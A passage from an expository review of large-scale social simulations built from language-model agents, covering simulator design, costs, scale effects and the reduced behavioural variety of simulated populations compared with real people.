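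The weak result on economic games is the more worrying one for structural risk, because a simulation of gradual disempowerment would need to predict whom people hire, what they buy and whether they trust someone else with their money. Those choices have something at stake, and so far agents built from interviews have predicted such choices no better than agents given a list of demographic facts.

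## How agents are joined into large simulated populations

However accurately each agent predicts a person's choices, a simulated population needs at least four parts besides its agents. A network records who is connected to whom. An environment holds what the agents share, such as streets, prices or a stock of posts, together with the rules for changing it. A scheduler determines which agents act at each moment, and an exposure rule, such as the feed on a social network, determines what each of them sees. In Smallville, the map largely determined who met whom and what each agent saw, because agents noticed whatever was near them. The designer of a million-agent simulation has to specify each of the four parts separately.

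### A society written as a game

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, put all of these parts into one definition, which takes the form of a Markov game. In a Markov game several players act repeatedly, and what happens next depends only on the current state and on what they do now. Li and Tao define a simulator with *N* agents as

Sim = (*E*, *G*, *C*, {*Mᵢ*, *Oᵢ*, *Aᵢ*, *Pᵢ*, *Uᵢ*, *Rᵢ*}, *D*₀, Sch, Vis, Tr),

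where the symbols in braces repeat for every agent *i*. The examples below imagine a simulated social network.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | Possible states of the environment | Posts, their likes, the moderation policy |
| *G* | Possible states of the network | Who follows whom |
| *C* | Outside conditions | An election, a breaking story |
| *Mᵢ* | Possible mental states of agent *i* | Beliefs, preferences, memory |
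| *Oᵢ* | What agent *i* might observe | The posts on its screen |
| *Aᵢ* | Actions open to agent *i* | Post, repost, follow, do nothing |
| *Pᵢ* | Policy, which turns an observation and a mental state into an action | The language model and its prompt |
| *Uᵢ* | Update rule for the mental state | How reading a post alters an opinion |
| *Rᵢ* | Reward, meaning the benefits and costs that institutions attach to actions | Suspension for abuse |
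| *D*₀ | Distribution of starting conditions | Who the users are and what they already know |
| Sch | Scheduler | Which users are online now |
| Vis | Visibility mechanism | The feed algorithm |
| Tr | Transition rule | How posts and follows change after users act |

The program draws a starting state from *D*₀ and then repeats five steps. Vis gives the agents their observations, Sch selects which agents will act, *Pᵢ* produces an action for each selected agent, *Uᵢ* updates the mental states, and Tr changes the environment and the network. There is no separate step for the rewards *Rᵢ*, and they do not appear in the formula for *Uᵢ*, so an incentive reaches an agent only if the designer also builds it into the environment or into what the agent sees.

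The language model supplies *Pᵢ* and sometimes *Uᵢ*. Li and Tao argue that researchers have put most of their effort into making this part believable, although the other parts often drive the outcome. The same people can behave quite differently under another voting rule, pricing mechanism or recommendation algorithm. A simulation that consists only of agents exchanging messages has no feed, so a researcher can test a change to the feed only by describing it in the prompt. Starting conditions raise a similar problem. A researcher who puts a new law into every agent's prompt assumes that everybody has heard of it, but much of what happens after a real law passes may be the slow and uneven spread of the news.

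In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) show how much changing only the network can affect opinions. They gave 1,000 agents random opinions on a scale from sceptical to supportive and ran the same population for 20 simulated days on six different networks. On the three sparse networks, where agents had about six links or fewer on average, opinions stayed about as spread out as before, and sceptics and supporters each made up between 33% and 39% of the population. On the three dense networks, where agents had about 54 links each, sceptics rose to between 49% and 64% and supporters fell to between 5% and 16%. One of the dense networks was a sample of real friendships from the streaming site Twitch, and its results were similar to those of the artificial networks of the same density. All of a speaker's neighbours heard each message,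 so the dense networks also delivered at least nine times as many messages per speaker. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the network's shape from the effect of the number of messages.

Li and Tao consider two objections to writing out the environment's rules. The first is that sufficiently human agents would produce a realistic society by themselves. They answer that even a faithful agent can respond only to what it sees and do only what the simulation permits. The second is that writing out the environment brings back the hand-made rules of older agent-based models and reduces the language model to narrating a process the designer fixed in advance. Li and Tao accept that this can happen, but point out that leaving the rules out just moves the assumptions into prompts and scheduling code, where other researchers will have trouble finding them. This is a persuasive argument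 for stating the rules, though a clearly stated rule can still be wrong.

### A million users, most of them silent

OASIS is a simulator of the social networks X and Reddit for up to a million users. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, gave its agents 21 possible actions, including one for doing nothing. The scheduler stores 24 numbers for each user, one for every hour of the day, which are the probabilities that the user is active. The feed in the X version mixes posts from accounts the user follows, ranked by likes, with posts from strangers. It ranks the strangers' posts by

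*score* = *recency* × *followers* × *similarity*,

where similarity compares the post with the user's profile and recent posts. The follower term is the logarithm of the author's follower count to base 1,000, with a minimum of 1. An author with a million followers therefore gets twice the score of one with 50, and the first 999 followers make no difference at all.

The million-user run tested how news spreads. Yang and colleagues took four true stories, wrote a false counterpart for each, and had a prominent account post both. At each step, 196 prominent users each had a 10% chance of acting and a million ordinary users each had a 1% chance, so about 10,000 agents called the language model. The model was Llama 3 8B, a small open model even at the time. The run covered three simulated hours in 60 three-minute steps and took up to a week on 24 A100 graphics processors. About 55% of ordinary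 users (0.99⁶⁰) never acted in that time.

On all four topics, the false story generated more posts than the true one. This matches well-known findings about real rumours, but the false stories were also more dramatic, and duller ones might not have spread so well. In one pair, the true story was that Amazon was expanding drone delivery in some cities, and the false one was that it would get rid of all its delivery drivers within two years.

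Yang and colleagues compared their simulator with 198 real repost cascades from Twitter, each involving between 100 and 700 users, whose profiles, follows and habits they copied into the simulator. They did not compare the million-user run with human data. The number of users reached and the breadth of the simulated cascades followed the real curves with an error of about 30%. The simulated chains of reposts were shorter than the real ones, which they attribute to a cruder feed and cruder user profiles. In the Reddit simulation, agents treated a comment that started with one like much as people had in an earlier experiment. When a comment started with one dislike, agents tended to add more dislikes, whereas people were more likely to offset it.

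Tests that removed parts of the simulation but left the agents' language model unchanged support Li and Tao. When Yang and colleagues switched off the feed's recommendations, most cascades died early, leaving little more than one popular account broadcasting to its followers. When they made every user active in every step, the simulation no longer matched the real timing well.

To create the starting population for their large runs, Yang and colleagues drew age, personality and profession independently. This keeps the distribution of each attribute accurate but can produce unrealistic combinations, such as large numbers of 19-year-old executives. Li and Tao warn against this method because a society depends on which attributes occur together.

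### A city of 10,000

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has fewer agents but a much more detailed environment. It includes a road map with traffic, buses and taxis, a social network with moderation, and an economy with firms, taxes and a bank that adjusts its interest rate. Each agent has emotions, needs and attitudes, which lead it to work, travel, shop or write to a friend. The agents run independently and receive messages as they arrive, so none has to wait for a turn.

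With 10,000 agents, Piao and colleagues counted 5 million interactions, or about 492 per agent per day. Of these, 466 were a program reading the map, and only nine were messages to other agents. The number of interactions is therefore a poor measure of how much social life took place. In their speed test, 10,000 agents made about 54,000 calls to the model DeepSeek-V3. All the agents took part in each round, so each made about five calls per round if the total covers one round, or about one if it covers all five.

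In the closest comparison with real data, Piao and colleagues placed 1,000 agents in Columbia, South Carolina, and gave them the weather from Hurricane Dorian in 2019. The share of agents who travelled fell from between 70% and 90% to about 30% when the storm arrived and then recovered, and the daily number of trips followed roughly the same curve as records of real movements. The program already uses the weather to set how far an agent may travel, so the fall itself is not very surprising. Its size and timing are more informative, and these differed somewhat from the real data at the height of the storm.

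Piao and colleagues also simulated a basic income of $1,000 a month. The agents consumed more and scored lower on a depression questionnaire, both changes in the same direction as in a real trial in Texas. But the simulated economy has no unemployment or wage bargaining, as the researchers acknowledge. These omissions would be serious in a study of gradual disempowerment.

Project Sid places its agents in the video game Minecraft, whose fixed rules determine what players can gather and make. Piao and colleagues class it among the systems that support between 1,000 and 10,000 agents. An agent can't get around the rules of a game as easily as those of a world described in text, since a player without wood can't build a table, whatever it says. However, the rules of Minecraft are very different from those of a labour market.

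### Avoiding the language model

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a trade-off in large simulations between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent. Builders who want more agents with the same computing resources look for decisions that don't need a language model.

The simplest method is to use ordinary rules for routine behaviour. In AgentSociety, the model may decide that an agent wants a café, but a formula picks which one:

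*P*(*j*) = (*S*ⱼ ÷ *D*ⱼ^β) ÷ Σ (*S*ₖ ÷ *D*ₖ^β),

where *S* is a place's attractiveness, *D* its distance, and β sets how strongly distance puts people off. The sum covers all the candidates. If two cafés are equally attractive, one is 1 km away and the other 2 km, and β is 2, the agent goes to the nearer one with a probability of 80%. Geographers have long used this gravity model for real travel. It is cheap and probably more accurate than asking a language model, but it also means that a realistic pattern of movement is partly evidence for the formula. HiSim, another simulator of social media, applies rules to whole agents. According to Li and Tao, it runs 300 core users on a language model and handles the rest of its 1,000 users more simply.

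Another method is to query the model once for each type of person. Chopra and colleagues (2024) did this in AgentTorch, which Yang and colleagues list at 8.4 million agents. The model predicts how an archetype, such as a person of a certain age and gender, would behave, and the simulation applies the answer to everyone of that type. With eight age bands and two genders, for example, 16 queries would cover the whole population at each step. This greatly reduces the number of queries, but any differences between people of the same type must come from other parts of the simulation.

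Light Society, built by Guan and colleagues, goes furthest. Its largest run simulates a billion agents without live calls to a language model. The run models how opinions spread on statements such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment". The best-connected fifth of the agents are influencers, and the rest only listen. In each of 100 rounds, 1% of the influencers, about 2 million agents, speak to all the listeners linked to them.

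To replace the language model, Guan and colleagues first asked Gemini 2.0 Flash about roughly 400,000 encounters on each topic. In each encounter, one person speaks to another, both with a given background and opinion, and Gemini gives the listener's opinion afterwards. They then trained a small neural network, called a surrogate, to predict Gemini's answers. There are 10,000 backgrounds and three opinions (agree, disagree and neutral), so an encounter can take 10,000 × 10,000 × 3 × 3 forms, or 900 million. They computed the surrogate's prediction for every form in advance and stored the results in a table, so each encounter during the run takes a single lookup.

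With a billion agents and 10,000 backgrounds, about 100,000 agents share each background. Two listeners with the same background and opinion always react the same way to the same speaker, and neither remembers earlier conversations. The run is closer to a traditional agent-based model with a very large rulebook, which a language model helped write, than to a billion agents like John Lin.

The surrogate also makes mistakes, which may not cancel out. On the unemployment topic, the version of the chosen network most accurate on individual answers was still 8.6 percentage points off on the share of encounters that change the listener's mind. On another topic, whether people will build a city on Mars within 50 years, two versions of the network were almost equally accurate on individual answers, but one missed that share by 7.1 points and the other by 2.5. Guan and colleagues use both measures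 to choose a surrogate. They also ran a network of 10,000 agents with the surrogate handling none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the encounters. The opinion curves kept the same general shape.

The results of five runs with a billion agents had a relative variation below 0.01%. Using so many agents removed random error that was already tiny, but this precision does not show that the results are accurate, because they also depended on the arbitrary choice of language. When agents discussed whether short videos reduce attention spans, the listener's opinion changed in 30.1% of encounters in Chinese and 25.3% in French.

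| System | Largest run | Agents calling a language model at each step | Comparison with human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 1 million users | About 1% | 198 cascades of 100 to 700 users |
| AgentSociety | 10,000 residents | All, with roughly one to five calls each | Movement of 1,000 agents during a hurricane |
| Light Society | 1 billion agents | None | None for the billion-agent run |

### A town where money stopped moving

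Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, prioritised detail over population size. They put 100 agents in a model of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 real places and 3,981 priced menu items. Each agent has a wallet and a bank balance, can see up to 80 metres, and chooses among 19 actions, such as buying food, starting a shift or inviting someone to talk. Some own businesses and can set prices and wages. Money enters from tourists or a government account, and the software checked that the accounts balanced after every simulated hour.

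The researchers kept 91 of the 98 runs they started. Most lasted two simulated weeks, four lasted 12 and one lasted 26. Apart from a set of 18 that used another model, nearly all used Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers had planned 30 random starting points for each main condition but got only nine, so their best evidence comes from comparing runs with matched starting points, or agents within the same run.

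Regmi and colleagues compared runs with a steady flow of tourists to runs with a steady flow twelve times as large. They tested a temporary surge separately. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high with more tourists. The software recorded every transaction, so they could split that figure exactly into two factors: 1.50 times as many businesses made sales, and revenue per active business was 3.07 times as high. The extra revenue stayed with the businesses, as total wages rose by only 3%, which is within chance. Wages were equal to 90% of revenue with fewer tourists and 20% with more. About 0.3% of menu prices changed at either level.

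Part of this result comes from the town's design. Menus begin with fixed prices, and no rule raises wages when a shop is busy, so prices and wages changed only if an owner chose to change them. Owners rarely did, and agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the agents' passivity from that of the stickiness they built in. They suggest reminding owners that they could raise wages when a shift sells out and checking whether the money then reaches workers, but they haven't tested this.

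Money given directly to agents also barely circulated. On the second day of some runs, 20 agents chosen at random received 5,000 rupees each, about a fifth of a typical agent's wealth. Thirteen days later, 96.7% of the resulting gap between them and the other 80 agents remained. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the others, or 4% of the gift, and even that difference could have been due to chance. Regmi and colleagues compare this with the 20% to 50% of a windfall that human households usually spend. The agents' 4% is very low even allowing for two differences between the studies. The human studies usually give people months to spend the money, and the spending tools that Regmi and colleagues name are for buying food and paying other agents, so a richer agent may have had little to buy.

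The length of the run changed the conclusion about inequality. The correlation between agents' starting and final wealth rankings was 0.96 after two weeks, 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 in the single run of 26 weeks. Over the same periods, the share of agents who had moved to a different fifth of the wealth distribution rose from 21% to 45% and then 46%. A researcher who stopped after two weeks, as many in this field do, would have concluded that agents' wealth rankings barely change.

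Regmi and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. Removing the agents' tools for writing, searching and reflecting on memories had no detectable effect on any economic outcome, but with only six matched pairs of runs, they could have missed a moderate effect. The result is compatible with the Smallville interviews, because memory can make an agent's description of its life more believable without changing what the agent buys.

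When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, every outcome they compared changed. Median wealth fell by 23%, and the share of agents who changed position in the wealth distribution rose by 62%. All nine matched pairs moved the same way on each measure, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times. Some of the difference may come from gpt-oss's errors in using the tools rather than from different economic tendencies. The failure rate of economic actions more than doubled with gpt-oss, and the researchers had to change several technical settings to make it work.

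Under both models, between 94% and 97% of invitations to talk failed, usually because the software limited how many conversations an agent could join at once. The agents kept sending invitations even after receiving the error message thousands of times. With so few conversations, news of a better-paid job, for example, would have had trouble spreading through the town.

If the agents stand in for the people of Pokhara, the unspent money is an error. Treating the town as an experiment on a population of AI agents raises the question of what happens when such agents run businesses, but the answer depends on how passive they would remain in an economy with more dynamic rules.

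### The price of a million agents

The town's records allow a rough estimate of what a much larger society would cost. Its agents made 2.44 million decisions and used 21.5 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process and that companies charge for. That is about 8,800 tokens per decision. A million agents making one decision a day for 30 days would make 30 million decisions, so they would need

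30,000,000 × 8,800 = 264 billion tokens,

about twelve times the whole study.

One decision a day captures little of an agent's daily life, however. Across all the runs, which covered 1,722 simulated days, each agent made about 14 decisions per day. Simulating a million agents at that rate for a month would take about 3.7 trillion tokens. AgentSociety uses much shorter prompts, and its calls average only about 500 tokens. With one such call per agent per day, the month would take about 15 billion tokens.

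The estimates differ by a factor of nearly 250, even though the population and the number of days are the same. Readers can therefore infer very little about how much computation went into a million-agent simulation unless they also know the number of decisions and the length of the prompts.

### When size changes the outcome

Simulating a larger population is worthwhile only if it behaves differently from a smaller one, and often it won't. Guan and colleagues had pairs of agents play a trust game, in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to return. As they added players, the difference between young and old senders became clearer. But each pair played alone, so adding pairs only made the estimate of that difference more precise, as in a larger opinion poll, and could not produce a new social process.

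Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, propose a way to predict, before paying for a large run, whether a social mechanism will survive in a larger population. They write its effect in a population of size *N* as

*E*(*N*) = Σ *q*ⱼ(*N*) × Δⱼ(*N*) + interactions.

Each *j* is a route by which the mechanism can influence a decision. The exposure *q* is how often that route reaches a decision, and the response Δ is how much behaviour changes when it does. The last term covers routes that affect one another. A researcher can often work out *q* from the program's code and can measure Δ by asking individual agents to make a decision and comparing their answers.

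In one of Wu and Xiao's gossip simulations, for example, which used simple rules in place of language models, an agent whose partner had cheated told four others chosen at random. Relevant gossip reached 75% of decisions in a population of 10 but only 1.3% in a population of 1,000. They then replaced private gossip with a public record, which reached about 93% of decisions at every population size and had an effect of −0.48 on behaviour. Dividing −0.48 by 0.93 gives a response of about −0.52 per exposure. With private gossip, the formula then predicts an effect of about −0.39 among 10 agents and about −0.007 among 1,000, because agents in the larger population would rarely know who had cheated, even though they would punish known cheats just as readily.

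In another simulation, cooperation between randomly matched partners collapsed once the population reached between 20 and 40 agents, because the same two agents rarely met again. When agents kept the same neighbours, a stable minority went on cooperating in populations of up to 100,000. Wu and Xiao also found that the population at which gossip stops sustaining cooperation is proportional to the number of people each report reaches multiplied by how long the report lasts. Their first test of this relationship failed, apparently because agents could remember only 20 reports and new ones replaced old ones. The relationship held after they removed the memory limit and changed how they measured failure.

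A language model's response to complaints about a partner also depends on how the prompt words them. Five complaints are 12.5% of a population of 40 but 0.5% of a population of 1,000. Wu and Xiao detected no effect of population size on whether agents gave money to the partner when the prompt gave only the number of complaints and the population size. When the prompt also gave the percentage, population size affected giving in both model families they tested. Including the percentage could therefore change whether a reputation system looks stable or fragile at scale.

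They then built small societies of language-model agents with one scripted cheat. Gossip led to ten punishments with eight agents, but with 64 it influenced none of the 945 decisions. All their language-model experiments together took about 6,600 calls, a tiny fraction of what a large society would need.

The method has only modest precision. When Wu and Xiao applied it to a published model they had not built, they predicted the right kind of collapse, but at less than half the population size at which it actually occurred. The language-model results come from one kind of donation game, and the models changed during the work. In one case, the share of agents who gave money when they knew nothing about their partner rose from about 60% to 93% within days under the same model name. When the routes interact strongly, the method gives no overall forecast, and Wu and Xiao say so in those cases.

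Yang and colleagues found that agents in OASIS showed no herd effect on false posts when there were 100 of them but a clear one when there were 10,000, and took this as evidence that scale matters. However, they increased the number of posts along with the number of agents. With 100 agents, about ten were active at each step, and each read five of the 50 posts available in the feed. With 10,000 agents, about a thousand were active, and each read five of 5,000. In both cases, an available post had about one reader per step, so the typical post was no more exposed to the crowd in the larger society. But the larger run had a hundred times as many posts to average over, which alone could make a small effect visible.

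## Why simulated people vary less than real ones

Adding agents to a simulation averages out random error, but it can't add variation that the language model doesn't produce. Horton and colleagues often got 100 identical answers about snow shovels, and a thousand runs would probably have added little. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) call this the "average persona" because agents tend to give responses typical of a population and leave out much of the variation around them.

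Wu and colleagues judge a simulated population by its mean and its variance, which measures how far individuals lie from the mean. Five people who answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale have the same mean as five who all answer 3, but everyone in the second group agrees. In one of their examples, a game, players try to pick the number closest to two-thirds of the average choice. GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human choices, 33, 50 and 66, but picked other numbers much less often than people do.

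If a simulation has the right mean but too little variance, Wu and colleagues would still accept its conclusions about the general shape of a collective pattern, but they would be wary of exact proportions and individual agents' paths. If the mean is also wrong, they think the simulation may be of little use for learning about people.

Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation papers from 2023 to 2025, chosen for their venue or influence. Fourteen compared their results with human behaviour in some way. All 14 checked the mean, but only nine checked the variance, and seven of those nine found less variance than among people. Low variance appeared with simple and detailed personas, with several models, and in populations as small as two agents and as large as about a million, so no single design choice seems to be responsible.

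### What a narrow population gets wrong

A simulation can still answer some questions when its agents vary less than real people. Schelling gave all his counters the same threshold, and the board still became segregated. Wu and colleagues suggest asking whether the simulation could still answer the question if every agent were the average one. It usually couldn't if the question is about a tipping point, where a small push sets off a large change.

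The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model shows why variation among people matters. Each person in a crowd has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join a riot before that person will. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 joins next, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

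Now pull every threshold *t* halfway to the mean, which is 49.5:

*t*′ = (*t* + 49.5) ÷ 2.

The new thresholds run from 24.75 to 74.25. The mean is still 49.5, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is half what it was. Nobody starts a riot, because everyone is waiting for at least 25 others. If 24 outside instigators start one, nobody joins. If 25 do, the most willing person joins, bringing the total to 26. That is enough for the next two to join, and soon all 100 have joined.

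In a simulation with the narrow crowd, 24 agitators would have no effect and 25 would tip the whole crowd, whereas the real crowd needed none. Even the general shape of the pattern is wrong, which is why Wu and colleagues list tipping points among the questions that require realistic variety. Nine of the papers they reviewed asked such questions, and only four of those checked both mean and variance.

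Matching the standard deviation would not be enough either. If the person in the original crowd with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the mean and standard deviation would barely change, but only the person who started the riot would take part. The outcome depends on a few unusually willing people, whom an average persona leaves out.

### What causes the loss

Wu and colleagues attribute the reduced variation to the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. They argue that this rewards common expressions and suppresses rare ones. However, to predict well, a model has to assign a probability of about one in 20 to a view that one writer in 20 expresses, and it is penalized for assigning almost none. For this reason, Hu, Baumann and colleagues expect the first stage of training to preserve diversity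 (*SimBench*, 2025). A rare view can still disappear if few of the people who hold it write online, or if a researcher always takes the model's most likely answer.

Selecting simulation methods for accuracy reduces variation further. Suppose 100 people have the same profile, and 60 of them would answer yes and 40 no. Predicting yes for everybody gets 60 right but removes all the variation. Drawing each answer at random with the correct odds keeps the variation but gets only 52 right on average (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). A researcher who picks the more accurate method therefore loses the variation, unless the profile contains something that separates the 60 from the 40.

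There is better evidence that variation is reduced by post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) followed one model, Llama 3.1 70B, through a published series of these stages. At each stage, the model received short profiles of real respondents to the World Values Survey in 12 countries and predicted their answers to six questions. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions varied as much as the real answers.

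| Stage | Correct answers | Spread, all countries | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before post-training | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference tuning | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-tuned version, tuned again on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

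Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, halved the spread and improved accuracy by less than one point. The final ratio of 0.50 matches the reduction in the narrow crowd above. The base model's answers were more spread out than people's, and its average error was larger than at any later stage, so part of its variety was probably error.

One of the six questions asks how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The survey-tuned model predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents who were asked it. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44. Developers have good reasons to train an assistant to answer 1, but a simulation of Kenya in which everyone gives that answer would be poorly suited to studying domestic violence.

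Hu and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on questions from 20 datasets. Their score is 100 for a perfect match to the distribution of human answers and 0 for guessing that all options are equally common. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, and lowered it on questions where people disagreed most. They read the base models' probabilities directly but prompted the tuned models to state percentages, which may explain some of the gap between the two.

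They also estimate that the narrowing lowered tuned models' scores by only 1.74 points on average, while other effects of tuning, probably better instruction following, raised them by 6.46. Going back to base models is therefore not an obvious solution, since an agent that can't follow instructions is hard to use in a simulated town. *Emulate or Estimate?*, which also compares the two kinds of model, points out that earlier studies of the problem tested mostly post-trained models, so they could not separate the effect of post-training from other causes.

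The third possible cause is the shared model. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, correctly identified an agent's language model from its vocabulary 92% of the time, and its persona 33% of the time. Identifying the persona was harder because there were more personas than models to choose from, but a persona clearly does not hide the underlying model. Agents that run on the same model share its habits, whatever their profiles contain.

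### Measuring persona collapse

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, use the term persona collapse for a population whose members have different profiles but behave alike. They invented 1,144 personas with up to 26 attributes each, such as age, country, hobbies and medical history, and had eight models take a 44-question personality test as each persona. They treated each agent's answers as a point in a 44-dimensional space, so that each model's population formed a cloud of points. They then compared these clouds with the answers of the 2,058 Americans in the Twin-2K-500 dataset.

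The first measure, coverage, uses a sphere around each human point, just large enough to reach a set number of human neighbours, and is the share of these spheres that contain at least one agent. The second measures clumping by comparing the distance from random locations to the nearest agent with the distance between agents. It is about 0.5 for points scattered at random and nearly 1 for tight clusters. The third estimates the number of independent directions in which neighbouring points differ. It is needed because agents along a single line winding through the human points could still fall inside most of the spheres.

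| Population | Coverage | Clumping | Dimensions | Answer options in effective use, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 |

CoSER-Llama-8B, a model tuned to play literary characters, gave the middle answer 84% of the time. Agents run on MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-play model, vary more than people do, and a single diversity score would have ranked that model first. But its agents differ from each other in ways that people don't, so hardly any of them resemble a real person.

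Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 closed little of the gap. The results also depend on the task, since CoSER-Llama-8B gave a wider range of answers than any other model on a set of moral dilemmas. When the agents introduced themselves in their own words, 89% mentioned their gender and only 23% their social class. A simulated society could therefore look diverse and still have almost no class differences in what its members say.

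Xiao and colleagues found that a model which follows each persona more closely does not fix all this. Their personas included a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait, and the models that best preserved this order also exaggerated the differences. With Qwen3-32B, the high and low groups were 13.7 within-group standard deviations apart. Such a model can match every label and still produce a cluster of extreme introverts and a cluster of extreme extraverts, with few people in between.

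Xiao and colleagues compare the 13.7 with ordinary differences between human groups, which are usually below 0.5. This comparison overstates how much the models exaggerate, because the human studies did not sort people by the trait they were measuring. If trait scores follow a bell curve and people are sorted into thirds by score, the top and bottom thirds differ by about 4 on the same measure. But every model that followed its personas closely was above 6, so these models do exaggerate the differences between groups.

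The study does not establish why the simulated people vary less. It includes no base models, and Xiao and colleagues call post-training a plausible but unproven contributor. It also includes none of the large general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The invented personas do not describe the Americans they are compared with, so even a perfect model might not have covered the full range of the human data.

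### Racing to build AI

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) did test models from those three companies, using a game about the race to develop AI. Domingos and Han had already run the two-player version with people.

In every round, two companies choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves a company forward by 1, and Unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5. An Unsafe company earns 2.4 that round if its rival is Safe and 2.0 if its rival is Unsafe. A Safe company earns 1.0 or 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead wins a prize of 100, and tied companies split it. A winner may then suffer a setback that destroys everything it has earned, with probability

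*q* = *p* × (Unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds),

where *p* is 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. A company that finishes behind keeps its small earnings and faces no setback.

Suppose *p* is 90% and the race lasts nine rounds. Two companies that always play Safe end up with 59 each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, it takes the whole prize but runs a 10% risk of a setback, so it can expect about 99, and its rival is left with 8.6. If it plays Unsafe in all nine rounds against the same rival, it can expect only about 12. Each company is therefore tempted to be slightly less careful than the other, but has to guess how careful the other will be.

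Pham and colleagues compared 340 people with 60 records of play from each of seven models. They sorted the players into four rough types by how they opened and how they reacted to their rival and their position in the race. Cautious and aggressive starters were by far the most common types among people. The table shows five of the seven models.

| Players | Unsafe choices, first five rounds | Cautious starters | Aggressive starters | Other types |
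|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% | 21% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 83% | 17% |

At each level of risk, people's individual rates of Unsafe play covered nearly the whole range, while most models stayed in a narrow band. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in almost every decision when the risk was low and in almost none when it was high. The types are only a loose description, since the statistical boundaries between them are weak, but GPT-5-nano was clearly concentrated in one of them.

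GPT-5.4-nano looks like the best stand-in for people because it has nearly the same average and a similar mix of types, but it chooses its moves differently. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move, the rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. A forecaster who chose this model because its average matched would probably mispredict whether one company's restraint would lead another to slow down.

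A forecast of racing would also depend on the choice of model, since the average rate of Unsafe play ranges from 17% to 83% across models. If GPT-5-nano ran every company, the forecast would include no aggressive starters, although half the people in the experiment started aggressively and a single aggressive starter can take the prize from a careful rival. Even people in a laboratory game may be a poor guide to how executives of AI companies would act, and several of the models are the small, cheap versions in their families.

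It is also uncertain how well such models follow the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Although Qwen2.5-7B was not one of the seven, this gap is a reason to test how well a model follows the game before interpreting its moves as a strategy.

Greedy players were also missing from *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), which put 540 agents in a game about extracting a resource. None took the maximum throughout, even though 141 of them could stay solvent only by extracting heavily, which did no harm to anyone else. The human comparison comes from a different game, so the study can't show how many people would have taken more. But a population in which no one always takes the maximum is a poor test of a rule against overuse.

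### Attempts to restore the variety

The easiest way to add variety is to raise the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it gives less likely answers. Raising it from 0 to 1 in Ziaei's survey-tuned model changed 3.7% of the answers and moved the spread ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. Randomness is also a poor substitute for differences in personality. When MiniMax-M2-Her introduced the same persona three times, the introductions differed almost as much as those of different personas.

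Richer profiles are a more natural remedy. *The PIMMUR Principles* makes agents' profiles its first requirement, but Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, warn that varied initial profiles do not guarantee varied behaviour. Ziaei's profiles already covered trust, religion and broad values, and Ziaei calculated that the best single guess from them would keep about 31% of the human spread. The survey-tuned model kept much more in Western countries, but only 11% in Nigeria and 16% in Ethiopia, so its answers there did not reflect differences that the profiles contained.

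Ziaei hopes that long interviews, like those in Park and colleagues' study of 1,052 Americans, would do better. That is plausible for opinions, where the interviews clearly helped, but the evidence Ziaei cites is about accuracy, which can improve even when the simulated people become less varied.

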